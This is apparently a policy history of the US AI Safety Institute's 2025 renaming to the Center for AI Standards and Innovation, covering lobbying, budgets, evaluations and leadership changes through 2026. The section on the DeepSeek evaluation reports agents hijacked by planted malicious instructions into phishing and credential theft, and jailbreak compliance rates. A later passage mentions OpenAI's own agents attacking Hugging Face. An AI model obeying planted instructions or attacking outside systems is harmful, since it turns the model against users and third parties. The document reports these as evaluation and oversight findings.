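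Advocacy groups objected immediately. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the cuts would save a trivial amount and lose the country the "eyes and ears" it needed to notice when AI was creating nuclear or biological risks. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Both were already defending the institute on grounds that the new administration might accept. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that eliminating the institute would not make American companies more competitive and would weaken efforts to make AI safe and effective.

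On Monday 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about a seventh of the number reporters had expected. Axios (2025) reported that none of the 73 were technical staff and that 42 worked in the offices that carried out the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing.

Neither Axios nor Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reported how many of the fired employees worked at the institute. Some of the 31 people fired from outside the CHIPS offices may have been its administrative or policy staff. If Axios was right about technical staff, though, the people who tested models kept their jobs. In late May, Axios said the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts.

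Legal risk may explain why the department dismissed so few people. A federal judge in California had recently ruled that the government's personnel office had no authority to order other agencies to fire staff, although the ruling concerned other departments and Commerce still dismissed 73 people. Officials may also have decided that they needed NIST's scientists. Axios noted that DOGE had already asked some dismissed workers elsewhere in government to return.

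Supporters may also have helped keep the number of dismissals down to 73. The advocacy groups protested almost two weeks beforehand, and companies may have called officials privately. But the trade associations' joint letter could not have helped, because they sent it a week after the dismissals.

### The letters of March and April

Federal agencies had to send the White House their plans for further layoffs by the end of the week of 10 March, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback*. Supporters therefore still had good reason to write, with a few days left to influence a decision that could affect many more people than the 73.

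ARI organized the first of these letters, dated 6 March, through a new group of start-up founders called the AI Innovators Alliance (2025). ARI's executive director and 20 entrepreneurs and other technology figures wrote to Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. They asked both men to champion American standards for AI evaluation, safety, transparency and security, and said that understanding frontier models was the institute's job. They warned that without American standards, China or the European Union could write the rules. They also asked for wider access to computing power for researchers and more technical talent in government.

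In ARI's press release *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST*, MacKenzie quotes the group's executive director describing the institute as "squarely on the pro-innovation side". The founders could help make that case to a Republican administration, but they had little else to bargain with because they did not build the frontier models the institute wanted to test.

SIIA's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025) is a letter to Lutnick from eight organizations, sent on 10 March, about possible cuts at NIST. Four of the signatories were trade associations (SIIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition). The others were Engine, which speaks for start-ups, the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to a technology think tank, ARI and the Center for AI Policy.

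The eight defended NIST as a whole in their letter, without mentioning the institute or using the word "safety". They credited NIST's AI work to an order that Trump had signed in 2019. They also praised NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks and its non-regulatory approach. They warned that "downsizing NIST or eliminating these initiatives" would make it harder for American companies to lead in AI.

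The phrase "these initiatives" might have included the institute, but Lutnick could have closed it, moved its standards work elsewhere in NIST and still claimed to have followed their advice.

They also said they recognized "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach" that would get the most economic benefit from AI, and proposed "a reshaped approach" that would align NIST's expertise with "security and economic imperatives". Axios called the letter pushback, which fairly describes what the eight said about cuts. On the mission, however, they were offering to help with a change of direction almost three months before Lutnick announced one.

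SIIA had sounded very different a year earlier. When Raimondo published her plan for the institute in May 2024, SIIA's Lekas called it the "cornerstone for advancing the science of AI safety". That July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, the companies and groups asking Congress to authorize the institute quoted its slogan, "safety breeds trust".

Leaving out the institute's name may have been tactical. Officials who had just revoked Biden's AI order would have been hard to persuade to protect an office that his Commerce Department had created and that had "safety" in its title. A letter about Trump's own record at NIST had a better chance. ARI had defended the institute by name four days earlier, which supports this reading. If so, lobbyists who thought they could protect the institute only by not mentioning it were in no position to insist on what it did.

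Twenty-two House Democrats wrote to Lutnick on 2 April, and they did not name the institute either. Their letter appears in full in the Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney's *Reps. McClain Delaney; SST Ranking Member Lofgren; and Neguse Lead 19 Colleagues* (2025). The signers said the Commerce Department was looking to cut its staff by as much as 20 percent, and that a program encouraging federal workers to resign was already weakening NIST. They asked Lutnick to reinstate the people he had dismissed and to explain by 16 April how further cuts would affect each campus and project.

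The letter mentioned AI several times, including in a question about the race with other countries, but most of it was about NIST's older work and the places where its employees lived. NIST had more than 2,800 federal employees in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and another 560 in Boulder, Colorado. The signers paid particular attention to a group that maintains reference data on atomic spectra, because officials reportedly planned to eliminate the group. Zoe Lofgren, one of the letter's three leaders, knew about the institute because she had sponsored the 2024 House bill to authorize it.

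NIST thus had its own supporters, a much older and broader group than the institute's. They included legislators who wanted to protect jobs in their districts and the many industries that depended on NIST's measurements. Their support could protect the institute as long as the threat was a cut to NIST as a whole, but they had no obvious stake in how Lutnick described the institute's mission.

No Republican signed the April letter, although Republicans had sponsored both 2024 bills. Some may have spoken to Lutnick privately, as members of a president's party often prefer to do. The legislators who publicly defended NIST that spring were in the minority and could not delay anything Lutnick wanted.

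### Developers ask for different things

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with testing agreements, also responded in March to the White House's request for comments on AI policy. Both discussed the institute by name.

Anthropic (2025) urged the administration to "preserve the AI Safety Institute" and build on its agreements with companies. It argued on national security grounds, reporting that its newest model had improved at some tasks relevant to biological weapons, a finding it had checked with the American and British institutes. It also reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most questions about making biological weapons in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether American or foreign.

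OpenAI (2025) was more interested in changing the institute. It proposed that the Commerce Department oversee a voluntary partnership between companies and the government, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". The partnership would give American companies a single "front door" to the federal government. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in an interview that the institute could be the main point of contact.

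Under OpenAI's plan, officials would compare American AI with adversaries' AI, check foreign models for back doors and "malign influence", and coordinate standards for protecting frontier models from national security risks. Participating companies would get classified threat intelligence, an easier path to government contracts, strong protection for the information they shared, and relief from some state laws. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override those laws.

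Anthropic kept asking Congress to fund the institute. In May it was the only large developer among the 24 signatories of a letter to House appropriators (Public Knowledge, 2025). The signatories repeated the previous year's request for $47.7 million for NIST's AI work, this time naming the institute as a reason. The letter had about a quarter as many signatories as the April 2024 version. No trade association signed, not even BSA, which had helped lead the earlier letter. The organizers may not have asked the same companies, so the drop is at best weak evidence that industry support had fallen.

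### The new mission, line by line

By late May the Commerce Department had decided to rename the institute. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that an early draft of the press release gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nobody has publicly explained who removed "safety" from the draft name, or why.

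Lutnick's statement of 3 June, from the U.S. Department of Commerce, contains six tasks. Here they are beside the institute's earlier plans and work:

| Task in June 2025 | Closest earlier equivalent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Develop guidelines for measuring and improving AI security, and help industry write voluntary standards | Guidelines and standards for safety, security and testing | Kept, without "safety" |
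| Make voluntary agreements with developers and test for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covering research on capabilities and risks in general | Kept, with a narrower focus |
| Assess American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | None in the 2023 announcement | Added |
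| Look for security flaws, back doors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI | None in the 2023 announcement | Added |
| Work with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluations | A joint taskforce on testing AI for national security | Kept |
| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure American dominance of international standards | Cooperation with foreign partners on reducing risk | Largely replaced |

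Lutnick also said that the center would be industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and research. Biden had already given the institute much the same role in his national security memorandum of October 2024. The joint taskforce also continued and, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, was still expanding under the center's leadership in May 2026.

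FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the body's main role looked "more or less the same". That is fair for its testing, but several parts of the original mission had disappeared. The 2023 announcement had included standards for authenticating AI-generated content. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that Kelly had called watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic content from real, one of the institute's priorities. Lutnick mentioned neither this work nor the plan to give researchers a place to test for emerging risks. His list also omitted discrimination and other harm to individuals, which civil rights groups had hoped the institute would examine.

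Institute scientists could still propose projects on the omitted topics, such as watermarking, but could no longer cite the mission to justify them. Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" might also make it harder to justify research into dangers that no model has yet shown, such as a system acting outside human control. The text left a director free to allow or refuse this research.

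The institute's international work changed the most. Under Kelly, it had worked with allied governments to reduce risks from AI and to let companies compete on equal terms across borders. Lutnick told its successor to defend American companies against those governments' regulations. British and European scientists would have reason to be warier of a counterpart with the new instructions.

Lutnick sounded more hostile to the old institute than his list of tasks suggested. He complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute had only ever issued voluntary guidance. In the next sentence he promised that commercial AI would remain secure "to our national security standards", a contradiction that Carvao (2025) noted the following day. Lutnick seems to have been telling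 opponents of regulation that something had ended while asking the staff to continue much of their existing work.

### How the 2024 coalition reacted

On 4 June, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) responded with *BSA Welcomes Creation of Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), in which Aaron Cooper, its head of global policy, said the center could bring "needed clarity and consistency" to AI testing. He was pleased that companies would have one main contact in the government and that the center would draw on NIST's expertise. He did not mention the loss of "safety" from the name or of any particular line of work. Trade associations had also wanted clarity and a single contact in 2024, so BSA could reasonably feel that it still had the institute it had asked for.

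ARI was nearly as positive. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Carson welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", which he credited to support from legislators of both parties, industry and the public. He approved of the center's focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation and wanted Congress to give it enough resources and authority.

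Carson had an interest in presenting the outcome as a success, since ARI had spent more than a year lobbying for the institute and would need to work with Lutnick. But his reaction fits what he and Green-Lowe had said in February, when they defended the institute as a way to compete with China and notice nuclear and biological threats. The new mission explicitly covered biological weapons and competition with adversaries, and nuclear risks would fit under national security.

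The clearest public criticism came from outside the coalition. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued that the government was shifting its priorities from reducing long-term risks toward speed and global competitiveness. They wrote that a focus on security is easier to measure but may be too narrow to prevent harm to the public. They also connected the change to OpenAI's "front door" proposal and accused the administration of ignoring civil society.

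Their evidence was an analysis of 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI plans. They classified fewer than half of the submissions from large technology companies (41 percent) as favoring accelerationism, meaning faster development with less regulation. Almost 94 percent of civil society submissions emphasized the public interest, responsible AI or safety. These figures show a real difference in priorities, but they cannot show who opposed the new mission, because the comments covered AI policy in general and the White House had requested them before Lutnick announced the mission.

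### Did supporters lose, or did they agree?

Some evidence suggests that supporters tried and failed to protect the old mission. In 2024 they asked Congress for a statute, but Congress did not pass one. The start-up founders had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to lead on safety and transparency standards as well as security, but he chose a narrower mission. The public had only five days' notice that the name would change.

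A company that disliked the new mission might also stay silent to protect its other requests to the administration. OpenAI wanted help overriding state laws, and Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports.

Even so, the evidence that business did not oppose the reorientation is stronger, because companies' requests in March resembled Lutnick's changes in June. The trade associations suggested a shift toward security and economic growth, and he made one. Anthropic asked him to preserve the institute and its agreements for national security testing, and he kept the testing but dropped the institute's name.

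OpenAI's proposal was even closer to Lutnick's statement. Its "front door" corresponds to his "primary point of contact", and his list has counterparts to its suggestions about back doors, malign influence and comparisons with adversaries' AI. But the statement did not offer companies the protection from state laws or the easier path to contracts that OpenAI wanted.

The similarity does not prove that OpenAI wrote the mission. Lobbyists often propose what they think officials already want, and DeepSeek's release of R1 early that year had made Chinese models an obvious concern for both OpenAI and officials. But even if officials had the ideas first, OpenAI was not trying to keep the institute as it was, since it publicly suggested "reimagining" it in March.

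The developers' most powerful option was to withhold their models, but there is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic threatened to do so over the new mission. This resembles the worked example, in which companies would fight the institute's closure but not a change to its mission. The real companies may have gone further than tolerating the change, since some seem to have preferred the new mission.

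Some nonprofits had a greater stake in the institute's old mission than others. Groups that worried mainly about AI helping someone build a weapon could still expect the institute to test for that. The new mission didn't mention discrimination, but many of the groups concerned about it had left the coalition after April 2024, well before Lutnick took office. ARI, which had signed every major letter and was the group best placed to lead a protest, congratulated the administration instead.

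It is much less clear that supporters saved the institute from closure. Carson's claim that it survived because of their support is plausible, and officials did keep an office that Trump's opponents had created. But the February cuts were general, and no evidence has emerged that Lutnick had a separate plan to close the institute and dropped it under pressure. He had praised NIST's AI expertise before he took office, and by June he had found a use for the institute in testing Chinese models.

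## What helped the institute stay open after June 2025

The Trump administration's budgets for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 would have closed several NIST programs but not the institute. Four things may have protected it: money from Congress, its usefulness to the new administration, its usefulness to developers, and growing alarm about what the newest models could do.

### Ten million dollars a year

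Congress gave the institute $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. For fiscal 2025, legislators passed a law that continued existing funding for the whole year instead of setting a new amount.

In the summer of 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* proposed only $6 million for the institute for fiscal 2026. The final agreement, which House and Senate negotiators released in January 2026, raised this to "up to $10,000,000". Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes both that figure and the agreement's preceding sentence, which gives NIST "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement as a whole.

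Congress therefore set a minimum for NIST's AI work but only a maximum for the institute. Officials could have given the institute much less, spent the difference on other AI research, and argued that they were obeying the agreement. The first appropriation had the same weakness. Goldman (2026) recalls in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that Chuck Schumer announced it as "up to" $10 million. But the 2026 agreement made a quiet cut harder by barring agencies from reorganizing their activities or reducing listed programs without going through the appropriations committees.

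The money came with instructions from the Senate committee, which directed NIST to prioritize testing for AI capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm" and encouraged it to work toward testing the most capable models before their release. The committee also told NIST to assess advanced models from China and other adversaries and to publish regular unclassified assessments. Some of its requests covered work that Lutnick had left out of the institute's new mission, including a prize competition on ways to identify AI-generated content.

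Congress kept these instructions in the final agreement. The explanatory statement, excerpted in the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*, gives the language of the House and Senate reports the same weight as its own, except where it contradicts them. But an explanatory statement is weaker than a statute. The act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), treats the statement like a conference committee's account of its own bill, which agencies usually follow because they need the committees' goodwill, but which courts rarely enforce. In June 2026, five months after the bill passed, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments.

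The House passed the bill, part of a package of three, by 397 to 28, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15. ARI welcomed "a major increase" for NIST, and its president, Brad Carson, saw the funding as a sign that both parties were prioritizing American leadership in AI. Most of the increase was not for AI. Of the $690 million added to NIST's total, $663 million was for projects that individual members of Congress had requested, mostly for institutions outside NIST. The institute's funding stayed the same, so inflation slowly reduced its value.

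The institute also had some money that did not depend on the annual appropriations bill. Transformer put the institute's budget for the year at about $15 million, consisting of the $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. NIST's budget tables record transfers of $5.7 million in 2024 and $4.3 million in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs that fund. These transfers total $10 million, the same amount as the loan, so the institute may have been operating partly on money that officials arranged before Trump took office.

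### Work the new administration wanted done

In July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick announced the new mission, the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), the institute was to lead the government's evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including the risk that models could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It was also to work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects, help protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack, and help write security standards for data centers that handle sensitive government work.

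In the plan, the White House also told the institute and two research funders to give priority to AI control, which means keeping AI systems under human control. Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" had left it unclear whether the institute's staff could study that problem. The White House made clear that they could, though no supporter had publicly pressed for this.

Closing the institute would have meant moving its many assignments elsewhere, which would have been awkward but probably possible. The House committee noted that the Department of Energy's Office of Science had some of the country's best AI expertise and already ran classified projects. The assignments are therefore better evidence that officials wanted the institute than that they had to keep it.

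They did not yet want the institute mainly for testing American models before release. A week after the AI Action Plan came out, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, complained at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Biden's AI order had set "very weird, arbitrary limits around pre-deployment testing of AI models" (*Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). He was far keener for other countries to use American chips and models instead of Chinese ones.

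The institute's first big report under its new name served that aim. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, comparing them with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the main findings were:

- **Performance:** The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more.
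- **Cost:** One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
- **Hijacking:** Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
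- **Jailbreaking:** With a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- **Adoption:** Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

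Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evidence on cost was thin, since a single cheaper American model does not show that DeepSeek was expensive in general. The security evidence was much stronger, because the gap between 94 and 8 percent is too wide for the choice of benchmark to explain. A company deciding whether to build on DeepSeek would want to know about that gap.

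Jailbreaking and hijacking tests are safety tests, so the scientists were still doing what James Q. Wilson would have called the institute's critical task. They could also use the same methods on American models. But the published results pleased everyone with power over the institute. Lutnick got a report he could show foreign buyers, and American developers got an official finding that their products were safer than a rival's. A report like this makes an office more secure, but it doesn't show whether the office could survive publishing less welcome results.

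By March 2026 the institute was describing all its work in these terms. Its chief of staff's slides for NIST's outside advisers listed five focus areas (NIST, 2026): spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. The list did not include looking for dangerous capabilities in American models, although the staff had never stopped doing so.

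### What developers got from it

On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the institute evaluate their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). They joined OpenAI and Anthropic, which had renegotiated their 2024 agreements.

Five leading American developers were now working with the institute, including xAI, which had signed none of the 2024 letters to Congress, and Anthropic, which was fighting the administration in court. Goldman reports that officials had labeled Anthropic a national security threat after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. Anthropic had more reason than any other developer to stop cooperating, but the Axios article *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes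 a company spokesperson describing the partnership as "ongoing".

A single contact point was useful to a company in that position because the company could discuss a dangerous capability with scientists who knew the subject, even while its lawyers were arguing with another department. Closing the institute would have put those relationships at risk, because the agreements were voluntary and companies might have trusted a new office less.

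The tests themselves may have mattered less to developers. Transformer found that the reports OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American one. The American staff may have passed on findings that the companies kept private. But if their results had made a large difference to products, the reports would probably have shown some sign of it.

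Companies also had a defensive reason to sign in May. The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the White House was considering executive action that might require government clearance of new models. A developer that had already volunteered for testing could argue that mandatory testing was unnecessary. Because the companies may have been responding to the White House, the three new agreements are doubtful evidence of support for the institute.

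Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three agreements without explaining why. None of the companies is known to have objected. They may have cared only that the agreements remained in force.

### Mythos and the demand for testing

Officials became much more interested in testing in the spring of 2026 because Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in software, which raised the prospect of attacks on banks, power grids and the government's own systems. By early May the White House was considering an executive order on how to evaluate such models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that developers should release future models only after "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

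This differed sharply from Kratsios's complaint nine months earlier about arbitrary testing limits. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman it was "a 180". She also worried that officials wanted to use evaluations as a political tool.

The alarm made testers more valuable but did less to increase the institute's influence. According to Transformer, the institute played only a peripheral part in the Commerce Department's imposition of export controls on Mythos and Fable. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the decision came out of a struggle among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer concluded that the institute "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined."

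Another shock in July helped the institute's case for more funding. OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Obernolte raised the incident at a hearing the next day. Kratsios, who was testifying, agreed that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources" and said it needed them to recruit people who could earn far more in the private sector.

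These events cannot explain why the institute stayed open for its first ten months under its new name. By the time Mythos alarmed the White House, officials had already given the institute its Action Plan tasks and Congress had already funded it for the year. The events may have kept the institute from being weakened later, but it was not in obvious danger at the time.

### The framework that companies defended

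In February 2026, ten trade associations wrote to Lutnick asking him not to change NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to using AI safely. NIST published the framework in 2023 under a law Congress passed during Trump's first term, and it is part of NIST's wider AI program. Many companies have built it into their own procedures.

The Action Plan had called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* reports that lobbyists feared a wider rewrite could disrupt compliance work on which their members had spent time and money, and that states might respond with their own frameworks. The signatories included the American Bankers Association, the Consumer Technology Association and a carmakers' group.

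The Business Software Alliance and TechNet also signed. Both had been willing to accept a change to the institute's mission in 2025, but now they asked Lutnick not to change a document's contents.

Their members now had more to lose. If NIST rewrites the framework, a bank that has trained its staff on it, written its policies in the framework's terms and asked suppliers to do the same has to redo some of that work. No company had to redo anything when the institute lost "safety" from its name. This fits the worked example, in which companies fought only where they stood to lose.

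Timing is another possible explanation. Companies had seven months' notice that the framework might change, but the public learned the institute's new name only five days in advance. With longer notice, the associations might have tried to shape the mission as well. Judging by their March 2025 letter, they would probably have asked for something close to what Lutnick announced.

Supporters sometimes defend the content of the institute's work without having invested in it. The start-up founders who wrote to Lutnick in March 2025 asked for safety and transparency standards that did not yet exist, and Senate appropriators asked for work on AI-generated content although they had no compliance costs at stake. Investment seems to matter most for large companies and their associations, which have many other requests to make of the same officials.

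Even the ten associations were defending the framework's stability more than the passages officials disliked. They told Lutnick that the framework was "the ideal vehicle" to carry out the administration's priorities. Lobbyists told Axios that revisions were normal and that they expected one. If NIST had deleted a few references to diversity and left the rest alone, most of the associations' members would have had little to redo.

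It is unclear whether the letter changed Lutnick's plans. In an April letter to House appropriators from ARI (2026), twenty-six organizations still cited the framework's "widespread adoption" as one of NIST's achievements, so companies had not abandoned it. If NIST has since made only small edits, the associations may have prevented a larger rewrite, or officials may never have intended one.

### Three explanations for survival

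The administration tried to close other small programs, so low cost alone probably does not explain why the institute survived. The institute's $10 million is about half of 1 percent of NIST's 2026 budget. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) proposed ending its greenhouse gas measurement program and the Baldrige program, which gives awards to well-run organizations. Both belonged to a budget line that would have lost $20.7 million, so each must have cost less than that. The submission also proposed reducing or ending work on atomic spectroscopy, which House Democrats had tried to protect in April 2025.

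NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* is stronger evidence. It proposed cutting the agency by more than half, with two-thirds of the cut coming from local projects for members of Congress. AI was the only program it proposed to increase. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), all the new program money would go to the institute.

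| Program | Fiscal 2026 ($ million) | Requested for fiscal 2027 ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | 10 | 27 | +170% |
| All AI work at NIST, including the institute | 56 | 73 | +30% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 88 | 85 | −3% |
| Quantum science | 90 | 62 | −31% |
| Biotechnology | 57 | 38 | −34% |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175 | 0 | −100% |
| NIST total | 1,847 | 854 | −54% |

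Officials asked for 34 new AI positions while cutting quantum science, another of their stated priorities, so they had not merely overlooked the institute. They had probably settled on the increase before Mythos alarmed anyone, since agencies take months to prepare a budget. Five million dollars of the increase was partly for publishing evaluations of frontier models, but two months later the administration stopped the institute from publishing them.

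Outside support explains less of the institute's survival. In April 2024, 88 organizations, including five large developers, asked Congress for more money for NIST's AI work. In April 2026, 26 organizations asked. They were mostly advocacy groups, universities and small companies, and none developed frontier models. The administration requested a budget increase for the institute that same month, so public support from industry had shrunk while official interest grew. If outside support were driving the institute's budget, official interest would more likely have shrunk too.

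The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that helps small manufacturers across the country, is an example of a program with effective outside support. It has been authorized by statute since 1988. The administration proposed ending it in both budgets, but for fiscal 2026 Congress gave it the full $175 million and forbade any reduction in the number of active centers. Members of Congress had a local reason to protect it. They have not had to rescue the institute in this way, so it is unclear whether they would.

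Supporters may still have influenced what officials valued. The White House already had OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for the institute when it wrote the Action Plan. Congress also approved more money for 2026 than the Senate committee had first proposed, and private lobbying could have helped. Some of the institute's newer advocates had better connections to the party in power. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in 2026 that the institute lacked appropriate funding. An administration can more easily ignore advocacy groups that worked with its predecessor than a think tank on its own side.

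The best explanation for the institute staying open after June 2025 is that officials wanted its work, first to compete with China and later to deal with models like Mythos. Supporters helped describe that work in terms officials liked and helped maintain its annual funding. But the institute's position depended on officials continuing to find it useful, and they could decide which parts of its work were useful.

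## Dismissed directors and halted publication in 2026

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to nearly triple the institute's budget. That same month the White House reportedly forced out the institute's new director, and in June officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

### Two accounts of Collin Burns's removal

Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Post, he started as the institute's director on Monday 20 April and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which quotes the Post, attributes his removal to officials' concern about his time at Anthropic. The company was in a bitter dispute with the administration over the Pentagon's use of its models.

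According to the Commerce Department's account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published by the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but did not explain the decision. The article originally reported that Burns would leave the institute, according to a note at the end.

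In all the accounts, officials chose Burns and then dropped him within days. The accounts differ on whether he had started work and on who made the decision, though they could be compatible on the second point if the department selected Fall because the White House wanted Burns gone. The Post's version explains the timing better, since departments rarely recruit a director and find a better one in the same week. But it relies on anonymous sources, and later articles that repeat it, such as MeriTalk's, add little independent confirmation.

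If the Post was right, the institute lost a director because of his connection to industry. Burns's work at two leading developers had prepared him well to test their models, but it also tied him to Anthropic, which the White House distrusted. Anthropic could hardly have helped him, because defending him publicly would have made him look even closer to the company.

### Chris Fall's three months

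Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, a background less likely to worry the White House. He took over as officials were arguing about how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos model, and he held technical meetings on it in June. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* named Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and economic adviser Ryan Baasch as the people running AI policy. It mentioned Fall only as the official holding meetings in Washington while Lutnick was abroad.

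The department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates to replace Fall. Raman had been in office for only three weeks, so he must have started looking almost immediately, which suggests that the department knew early on that Fall would leave. However, its April announcement had called Fall the "next Director" without saying the appointment was temporary.

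Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while continuing to run NIST. The department said it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. Sixteen weeks later, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the institute still had no permanent director.

No legal deadline forces the administration to choose a director, because federal time limits on temporary appointments cover only posts that need Senate confirmation, and this one does not. Recruiting may also be difficult. An AI policy expert told Gold for an August CNN article, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, that the institute needed someone technical, politically skilled and well known enough to attract other experts. Many people with those qualifications have worked for an AI developer, and Burns's removal gave them a reason to hesitate.

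### What Executive Order 14409 changed

On 2 June Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA specializes in electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, and CISA helps protect civilian networks.

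The process was to work roughly as follows:

1. The government tests a model's cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defenses.

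The three agencies had to consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, through NIST. The order did not mention the institute, although it had been testing frontier models since the Biden administration and its agreements with developers already supported testing in classified environments. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June.

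The new group had its own weaknesses. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order also provided no new money and did not make clear who would do the technical work. The institute's scientists might therefore still run many of the tests, but the NSA would decide what the results meant for a model's status.

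The order covers cyber capabilities but not biological or chemical weapons. It does not ban publishing, and the three agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The decision to stop the institute's reports was separate.

### The halt and its exceptions

White House officials had begun restricting the institute's communications in May. Sources told CNN's Gold that the White House had the institute delete its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI a few days after posting it. Officials said the announcement would conflict with the order Trump was planning to sign. They also told the institute to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

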